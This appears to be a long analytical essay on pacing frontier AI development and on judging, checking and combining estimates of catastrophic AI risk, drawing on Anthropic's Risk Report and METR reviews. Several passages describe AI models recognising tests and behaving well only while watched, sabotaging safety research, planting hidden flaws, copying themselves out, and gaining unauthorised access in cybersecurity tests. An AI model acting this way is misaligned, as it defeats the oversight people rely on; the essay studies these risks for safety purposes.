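The wait would also delay superintelligence less than it might seem. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits after each new model using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped for a delay of a year or two. If each day of waiting kept adding about two days of delay, even a one-year delay would require a wait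 of nearly six months after every new model. The result comes from a single forecasting model, but the same reason would apply in most others.

Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improvement will reach the level that worries him after six more generations of Claude, a number he considers optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total.

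According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the 60 days to start later, only when the company releases the model to the public. Releasing a powerful model is risky because users may trick it into helping them do harm. Patel thinks using the model to build its successor is riskier still, so a company that doesn't trust its model enough to release it shouldn't use it to build the next one.

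This would make the rule much stricter. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, so under Patel's rule it couldn't use those models for capabilities research either. But a company eager to use a model for that research would have a new reason to release it before its protections against misuse were ready.

### What companies promised at the White House

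On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

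Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, though Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026) says in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that its terms amounted to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. That description may slightly understate the value of the audits, which could uncover problems that a company would rather not find. But an auditor can only check a company against some standard, and a company can pass an audit of its controls while scaling as fast as it likes.

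### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a number that all developers could use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens in which the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

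log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities as they reach scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse. He therefore proposes that developers promise not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

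Pachocki's limit is a capability threshold that several companies share. Its advantage over a fixed delay, such as a six-month pause, is that it would stay in place until the safety research succeeded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea to the White House accord, in which the companies agreed to develop safety standards, and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

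Perplexity is hard to measure fairly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 91 for both. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.70, while one that divides it into 182 tokens scores 0.50 and appears far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for this difference in tokens, but not for differences in training data.

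A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, and developers then improve their models by other means, especially reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's data show that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although almost three years separated them. An agreement among developers in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

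Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would restrict companies more now than it would have in 2023. Lorica reports that Anthropic nevertheless raised two objections. A limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The second objection applies to most pauses, because a company that spends six months improving its methods may make a bigger jump when the limit ends than it would have without a limit.

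In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that such a limit would probably do some good, but less than other forms of pacing. They worry that companies could manipulate the score, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text poorly and look weaker than it was. They still think a number is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but hasn't named a specific alternative measure. That complaint seems fair, because companies can't agree on a limit until they agree on what to measure.

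### The case for stopping outright

People who want a halt object that pacing lets frontier development continue when no one can tell how close catastrophe is. Häggström compares this to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who can't see the edge should stop. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading the November essay.

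MIRI has long argued that developers should stop because no present method would make superhuman AI safe. If that is right, a few more months of work with the same methods won't help much. In the example, A's risk falls by 60% in six months because its safety team knows what to fix. MIRI would reject that assumption for superhuman models, and would therefore also reject the calculation of how long A should wait, which depends on it.

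Some people who don't share MIRI's view also want a halt. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

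Amodei replies that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Leicht similarly worries that a country might halt and later have to resume from a worse position.

Lifland responds to the point about authoritarian states by saying he would resume development if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race. He would go only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Even a temporary halt would give up some of the American lead, and everyone would have to judge under great pressure whether the talks had really failed.

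The benefits are a good reason not to stop for ever, but whether to stop for five years depends mostly on Amodei's third reason, which is that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Someone who expects alignment to take a year or two of careful work can reasonably prefer pacing, but someone who expects it to take ten years, or doesn't know how long it will take, has much less reason to keep training stronger models in the meantime.

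Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic for running two races at once, spurring rivals on towards superintelligence while setting an example that makes them more careful. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because the standard of care it sets is "woefully inadequate". Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead. But he also accepts that a company in second place can set an example, which makes it harder to explain why Anthropic needs to be at the front while it asks everyone to slow down.

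### Competition law

If A and B agreed to wait six months, they might be breaking American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that jointly hold back a better product are restricting competition, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that such a ban can't be justified by claiming that competition itself is unsafe.

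The law is reasonable here, because if A and B agreed to wait, they would also protect their profits from competition with each other. Customers and smaller rivals could not tell a sincere safety agreement from one made to protect profits.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A statute would be the cleanest solution. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 days, A and B wouldn't need an agreement. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, which a voluntary accord can't do. Even if the administration promised not to sue, states and private companies still could. Until the law changes, sharing test methods and safety research probably carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train.

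### Checking that everyone complies

An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is keeping to a slowdown. A large training run needs an enormous data centre, but the same machines can serve customers or run safety experiments. A breach of the speed limit would be even harder to detect, since it might only involve researchers asking a new model for help a few weeks early.

Embedded evaluators could look at the computers' logs, talk to staff, and measure perplexity themselves on a text the company had never seen. METR's work at Anthropic shows why this access is valuable, because the private figures pointed to faster progress than the public report did. Secrecy also makes companies assume the worst about one another, but an evaluator working inside B could tell A that B was waiting, without revealing B's methods.

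Outside evaluators wouldn't catch everything. OpenAI itself missed the attack on Hugging Face, and an evaluator who relies on a company's monitoring can miss what the company misses. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and is most likely to do so when the evaluators have found something embarrassing. A legal right of access would prevent that.

### China and Washington

Ortutay reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That makes it hard for a plan to gain a year or two to work without China. If the United States slowed down by 18 months and China didn't, the American lead would be gone before the slowdown ended.

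Amodei wants to protect the lead with stricter controls on exports to China and supports three bills to do so. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. It is just long enough for A's six months, but Lifland concludes that the many years he has in mind would probably require an agreement with China. Export controls may make such an agreement harder to reach, though they also give the United States something to offer. Verification would be harder too, because Chinese and American companies would have to let foreigners see their most valuable secrets.

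The nearer obstacle is the American government. Parekh recalls that Washington dismissed the September essay as a hoax. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), Terry writes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, which suggests that executives who liked the idea of pacing were less keen on his rules. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Stanton reports that legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Democratic leaders have called for a bill, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

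Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that institutions and society's resilience matter more than how fast capabilities advance. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would help even if one developer ignored every agreement, and they don't require China's consent. They would also limit the damage from an AI system that escaped temporarily. Resilience offers less protection against an irreversible loss of control, because it mostly means being able to recover. Slower development is still useful against that danger, and governments would need some of the time gained to build the institutions that Kapoor and colleagues want.

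## How far a risk estimate can be trusted

All four answers use the safety team's estimate. Even developers who slow down together have to judge when the risk has fallen far enough for them to speed up again.

No AI system has yet caused an irreversible loss of control, so a safety team cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases. The team has to base its estimate on an argument, and Anthropic has published a long argument of this kind.

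### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 14, 2026) covers the company's models as of July 15. It considers three threat models, or ways a catastrophe could happen. A misaligned model could abuse its access inside an important organisation. AI could automate research and advance technology faster than people can handle. Or someone could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

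The argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a model could make a later catastrophe more likely. The model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could plant hidden flaws in code or corrupt the training data of later models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running unnoticed inside it. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

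The company then divides the risk into parts. One part comes from misalignment that arises by accident in training and works through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic treats accidental misalignment that does harm in some other way separately, and does the same for misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. It splits the first part again, into misalignment it already has reason to think exists and two unknown kinds. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear in many situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances that tests might miss. For each type:

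risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Five numbered claims fill in most of these factors:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
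| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm (Claim 4) | See probability | Low (Claim 5) |

Most of the table depends on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If models lack these capabilities, finding no sign of a dangerous kind of misalignment is decent evidence that it isn't there. Otherwise it is much weaker evidence, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the dangers well enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

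Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, grants that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. He also rejects Claim 6, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists undetected, the company's checks have already failed, so there is little reason to expect its safeguards to work. That seems right, because the last factor has to be the share of harm that gets through when the first check has missed the problem, and this share could be far higher than in ordinary use. He objects to Claim 7 on the grounds that Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained how it handles each, which tells readers little about how it would handle a ninth.

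Anthropic's ratings are words that it does not strictly define. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%, which would be an alarming chance of catastrophe. Two readers can understand the argument correctly, both assume that the harm would be a full catastrophe, and still get very different risks. A reader who takes "very low" in the second row of the table to mean 0.1% and "somewhat low" to mean 30% gets a risk of 0.03%. With 1% and 50% for the same words, the risk is 0.5%, about 17 times as much.

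Risks are also hard to add up when they are described in words. A total can't be smaller than its largest part, so if engineered misalignment alone poses a "low" risk, the total risk can't be "very low". Mowshowitz made this point in response to Anthropic's statement that its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall. Somebody at the company would probably have noticed the inconsistency if the risks had been given as numbers.

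### Why the rating rose

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". Because both ratings were "very low", readers couldn't tell whether the risk had grown by a tenth or tenfold. In June Anthropic corrected the summary of its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5, where it had written "low" instead of the main text's "very low" (Anthropic, 2026).

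Seven weeks later, "low" became the official rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and that it raised the rating because it had become less certain, without finding new evidence that its models were more dangerous. Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal documents, and the review reported that senior staff had argued on both sides. The review also described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published the criticism.

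Raising the rating was reasonable even though Anthropic had found no sign in those tests of its models pursuing goals of their own, because the incidents are evidence about whether the company would notice if they did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about past incidents of that kind, but several of the numbered claims depend on the assumption that Anthropic would have seen trouble by now, and the company took seven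 months to find the January incident.

### The survey behind a "very low"

In May 2026, METR published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which closely examines one of these ratings. Anthropic had concluded in its February report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that AI research would be among the first kinds of research AI could automate, and that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace even a junior researcher at Anthropic.

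Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so those tests couldn't show how much further its ability went. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

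All 16 people could have picked that answer while thinking the chance was 49%, so no survey result could have justified "very low", even with a thousand respondents. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

Five of the surveyed employees at first gave a higher probability than the others. Anthropic contacted only those five and concluded that the five had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But following up only on the worrying answers can bias the result even if everybody is honest. Respondents were also told in the survey's opening line that it was one of the main inputs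 for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

METR doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI tools speed up their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

The reasoning was also flawed, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger that Anthropic had described. Even if AI can't fully replace researchers, it could run all their experiments while people chose the direction, and progress could still speed up enormously.

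METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Much of the better evidence arrived only after release. A's directors have to decide before anyone has used the new model, so they would have had the survey but not the months of public use.

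### Attempts at real numbers

SaferAI, the French non-profit where Campos and colleagues developed their risk budget, has tried to replace such ratings with calculations. It has gone furthest with cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of different attacks. Each divides an attack into steps and includes estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts make these estimates from an AI model's scores on hacking tests. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

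In a made-up example, if 100 groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, the total damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the total rises to $400 million. Someone who disagrees can say which of the four inputs is wrong and often check it against police or insurance records.

Loss of control has no such records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe the unsolved problems. It compares two leading methods. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios, much as SaferAI's cyber models do. The other chooses thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes and effects in which each link has a probability.

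The earlier variation on the worked example, with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, a 20% chance that a flawed model escapes and a test that catches 60% of flawed models, is small enough to serve as a network. If the test passes every sound model and A's model passes too, the chance that it is flawed becomes

(5% × 40%) / (5% × 40% + 95%) ≈ 2.1%

and the risk falls to about 0.41%. A network makes this kind of updating routine, because a new test result changes every probability that depends on it. It can also run backwards, from the highest risk a company would accept to the test result it needs to see.

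Most of the work is in choosing the 5%, the 20% and the 60%. Jackson and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to structure a risk model, what to leave out, how to combine different kinds of evidence and how to validate the result. Validation is probably the hardest. An engineer who predicts that a part will fail once in 10,000 hours can run a thousand of them for a month and count the failures, but A can't repeat its scenario many times and count the catastrophes. At best, it can check some of the inputs, such as how often its containment stops a model that is trying to get out. Jackson and colleagues conclude that calculation alone won't be enough, and that progress also needs independent evaluators and institutions that keep the risk models up to date.

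### The chance that the argument is wrong

A precise calculation can still mislead if the argument behind it is flawed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Physicists had argued that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had an extremely small chance of destroying the Earth. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound, but the public needs the overall probability, which also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong.

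The argument is either sound or unsound. The chance that it is sound and a catastrophe happens is the chance that it is sound multiplied by the risk in that case. The same goes for an unsound argument. Since the two cases can't both hold, their probabilities add up:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose A's safety team argues that the risk is 0.01%, exactly A's limit. There is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and in that case the risk is 10%. Then:

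0.01% × 95% + 10% × 5% = 0.0095% + 0.5% ≈ 0.51%

The total is about 51 times the team's figure, and 98% of it comes from the chance of error. If the team changed its model so that the argument implied a tenth of the risk, the total would only drop from 0.51% to 0.50%. If a check by outsiders halved the chance of error, the total would drop to 0.26%. To stay within its limit, A would have to be 99.9% sure that the argument was sound, even if the argument implied no risk.

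A risk estimate can be wrong because the underlying theory is false, the model leaves something out, or someone makes a mistake in the calculation. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The explosion was far larger than the bomb's designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute.

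In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' help with chemical and biological weapons "very low". It later discovered that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons hadn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, and the February report hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk. More careful estimates of the risks it did consider wouldn't have caught the problem. Anthropic searched the exchanges, found no clearly concerning misuse, and retroactively raised its February rating to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other problems of this kind exist.

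The weakest number in the calculation is the 10% risk assumed if A's argument fails, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. METR thought this was the case with Anthropic's February argument about research. If the risk were only 0.1% when A's argument fails, the total would be about 0.015% instead of 0.51%. To choose between those figures, A has to ask what it would believe about the model without the argument. For a weak model the risk would be small anyway, but 10% is easier to defend for one that could plausibly take over a data centre.

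If the 1% in the main example is what A's staff believe after allowing for their own mistakes, it already includes the chance of error, and applying the formula would count that chance twice. If the 1% is instead the output of an argument with the same 5% chance of being unsound and the same 10% risk if it is, the true risk is 1.45% for scaling now and 0.88% for waiting. Waiting then lowers the risk by 0.57 percentage points instead of 0.6. The difference is small because the possible error adds about the same risk to both options. So the chance of a faulty argument matters far more to a company with a low fixed limit on risk than to one weighing a delay. It also matters to the decision about delay if A would spend the six months looking for the fault.

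### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a bridge, an AI model may react to being tested, which weakens safety arguments about it. Anthropic says its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its analysis.

In A's network, suppose half of the flawed models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The test then catches 30% of flawed models instead of 60%. A model that passes has a 3.6% chance of being flawed, and the risk is about 0.71% instead of 0.41%. A would lose half the benefit of the test without seeing any change in its results. The flawed models that get through may also be the cleverest, and more than 20% of those might escape.

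Anthropic believes that the model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them more if the model is dangerous. His point holds for any test of this kind. A harmless model behaves the same whether or not it recognises the test, but a dangerous one may behave well only because it recognises it, so good results are least informative when the model is dangerous.

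Testing can miss a rare failure even if the model never recognises that it is being tested. Testers usually look for inputs that make a model misbehave, but Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that there are far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in ten million. Testers who try 100,000 random inputs have about a 1% chance of finding the problem, but customers who send a billion would trigger it about a hundred times. A well-designed search does better than a random one, but finding nothing still doesn't translate into a probability of failure.

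### The case for ignoring such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that policy shouldn't rely on these probabilities at all. They distinguish three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car crashes. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with asteroid impacts. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past events to count and no theory to calculate from, which leaves the third, people's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as guesswork made to look precise.

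They don't think a forecaster's good record elsewhere solves the problem. Someone who predicts elections well has shown skill with events that happen fairly often. Testing whether a forecaster who says 1% is more accurate than one who says 0.01% would take hundreds of comparable cases, since if each of a hundred events had a 1% chance, there would still be a 37% probability that none happened. They add that governments owe people reasons for restricting what they may do, and that a number without a good justification isn't one. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is large or small.

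The usual reply is that a decision made without a number still implies one. In the worked example, a catastrophe costs $8,000 trillion. Suppose again that having the model six months sooner is worth $5 trillion to the world. If A's directors accept those values and scale now, they are acting as if six months of safety work would lower the risk by less than 0.0625 percentage points. If they refuse to write that down, they are still acting on the same assumption, but nobody can examine it.

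The reply succeeds against directors who think that leaving out the estimate makes them neutral. It doesn't show that the safety team's estimate is accurate, and a director who rejects expected value needn't accept the implied estimate either. But it suggests a better way to work out how accurate an estimate has to be. The team thinks that waiting lowers the risk by 0.6 points, nearly ten times the break-even figure, so waiting would still be better if the team had overestimated the reduction by a factor of nine. The five individual estimates differ by much more than that. If all five staff members think waiting removes 60% of the risk, the two who put the risk at 0.01% and 0.1% should favour scaling now, and the other three should favour waiting.

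Narayanan and Kapoor demand reasons from governments that restrict companies, but their demand seems to apply at least as strongly to a company that exposes 8 billion people to a danger. If nobody can justify the estimate of 1%, nobody can justify an estimate near zero either, and A would need an estimate near zero to say that its model is safe.

### Making an estimate checkable

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes much the same complaint as the sceptics but concludes that the field needs far more concrete evidence about loss of control and about what companies do to prevent it. She thinks this has to come before outside evaluators can verify companies' safety claims, as many people want, because the claims are too vague to verify. She also wants companies to publish more of this evidence, and outside investigators to work like scientists, testing hypotheses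 and publishing their data along with their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity in September.

Publishing evaluations in detail would let companies copy each other's methods. Cotra says that rivals find it hard, for legal and social reasons, to share details in private, so they mostly learn from public documents, which seldom go into enough detail. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster development, could also contribute. Readers could also see whether an evaluator's investigation was tough or friendly, which they can't tell from a verdict alone.

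An early test of the proposal came in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation for which Anthropic had given it access to much of its internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which made it especially important for outsiders to see it.

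Anthropic again wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a serious reason. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which the public sees some of the evidence and a smaller group sees more. A government body could belong to that group, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand METR's full report. Tiered disclosure would let a few more people check for mistakes, though far fewer than publication would.

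How far an outside review can be trusted also depends on the terms the evaluator worked under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the argument behind the new "low" rating. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers can see only the reviews it has allowed, so even a favourable review is weaker evidence. METR expects different terms for its later work.

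A company could also make its estimates easier to check without revealing secrets. It could attach a range of probabilities to each rating, so that "low" means the same in August as it did in February, and say in advance what evidence would move a model from one rating to another. It could also publish forecasts of smaller, near-term events, such as a model escaping its test environment within six months. If one view of A's models implies a 5% chance of such an escape and another implies 50%, an escape would multiply the odds of the second view relative to the first by ten. A team that is repeatedly surprised by small incidents has probably underestimated the risk of catastrophe too, although forecasting small incidents well doesn't guarantee a good forecast of a catastrophe.

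Some inputs can be measured directly. A could have one group plant hidden flaws in some copies of a model and ask another group to find them without knowing which copies are flawed. If the second group catches 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A's risk after testing would then lie between about 0.2% and 0.6%. That range assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. A could partly test this assumption by asking outsiders to design flaws that are as hard to find as possible.

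## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Company A's five safety staff put the risk of scaling now at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Experts elsewhere disagree about as much. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest probability but take it seriously because it would be so severe. Company A has to make a single decision, so someone has to combine the five estimates into one.

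The team reported the median, the middle of the five estimates. Another common rule is the arithmetic mean, the sum of the probabilities divided by five. A less familiar rule is the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability *p* into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

| Rule | A's pooled risk | With a limit of 2% |
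|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | A may scale |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2% | A may not scale |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.66% | A may scale |

The choice of rule wouldn't matter under the much stricter limit of 0.01% discussed earlier, because all three results are well above it. But the choice can change what A's owners want. Suppose all five staff agree that six months of safety work removes 60% of the risk. Waiting costs the owners $10 billion. It saves them an expected $6 billion if they use the median and $31 billion if they use the mean, so they should wait only if they use the mean. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the five estimates can therefore pick the one that gives the decision they prefer.

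### What each rule assumes

Averaging the probabilities is right if one of the five staff understands the danger correctly and A has no idea which one. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the overall risk is the mean of their estimates. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean partly on this ground, and Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the same condition formally in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The essay also points out that decisions depend directly on probabilities. If a catastrophe costs $8,000 trillion, a one in five chance that the risk is really 20% adds $320 trillion to the expected loss, however confident the other four are.

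One person can dominate the mean. Here the 20% estimate accounts for 4 of the 5.2 percentage points. A commenter on the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. Their mean is about one in 100, which makes the tickets look like a bargain. Another commenter replied with the example of a genetic sequence. Nine people judge from its length that they will almost certainly never catch a virus containing it, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. The numbers are the same in both examples, so A has to question its most worried employee to find out whether that person is confused or well informed. It should question the person who said 0.01% just as closely. Anthropic failed to do this when it followed up only the worrying answers in its staff survey.

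The geometric mean is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to very low estimates. If the most optimistic employee said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.66% to 0.27%. This sensitivity makes sense if people give extreme answers because they have strong evidence. One commenter simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different times. The more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more evidence, and the geometric mean performed better than the arithmetic mean.

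*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) presents the geometric mean as the natural choice for people who have the same information but interpret it differently. Its main advantage is that the group gets the same answer whether its members hear a piece of news before or after they combine their estimates. Suppose A finds a warning sign that is ten times as likely in a dangerous model as in a safe one. If the staff revise their estimates and A then takes the arithmetic mean, the combined estimate is 23%. If A takes the arithmetic mean first and then revises it, the estimate is 36%. The geometric mean gives 6.3% either way, so a manager couldn't influence the result by choosing when to share the news.

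The geometric mean has its own flaw, which is that the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%. In the essay's example, three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean gives each outcome about 31.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Rescaling corrects the total, but then the probability of one outcome depends on which others somebody thought to ask about.

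The median is appealing because one extreme estimate can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. If the highest estimate rose from 20% to 90%, A's median would still be 1%.

All three rules assume that the five people answered the same question. If each instead estimated a different route to catastrophe, such as sabotage of safety research or escape onto outside computers, A would need the probability that at least one of the five happens. If the routes are independent, that probability is 1 − (0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8), or about 25%, and every average is far too low.

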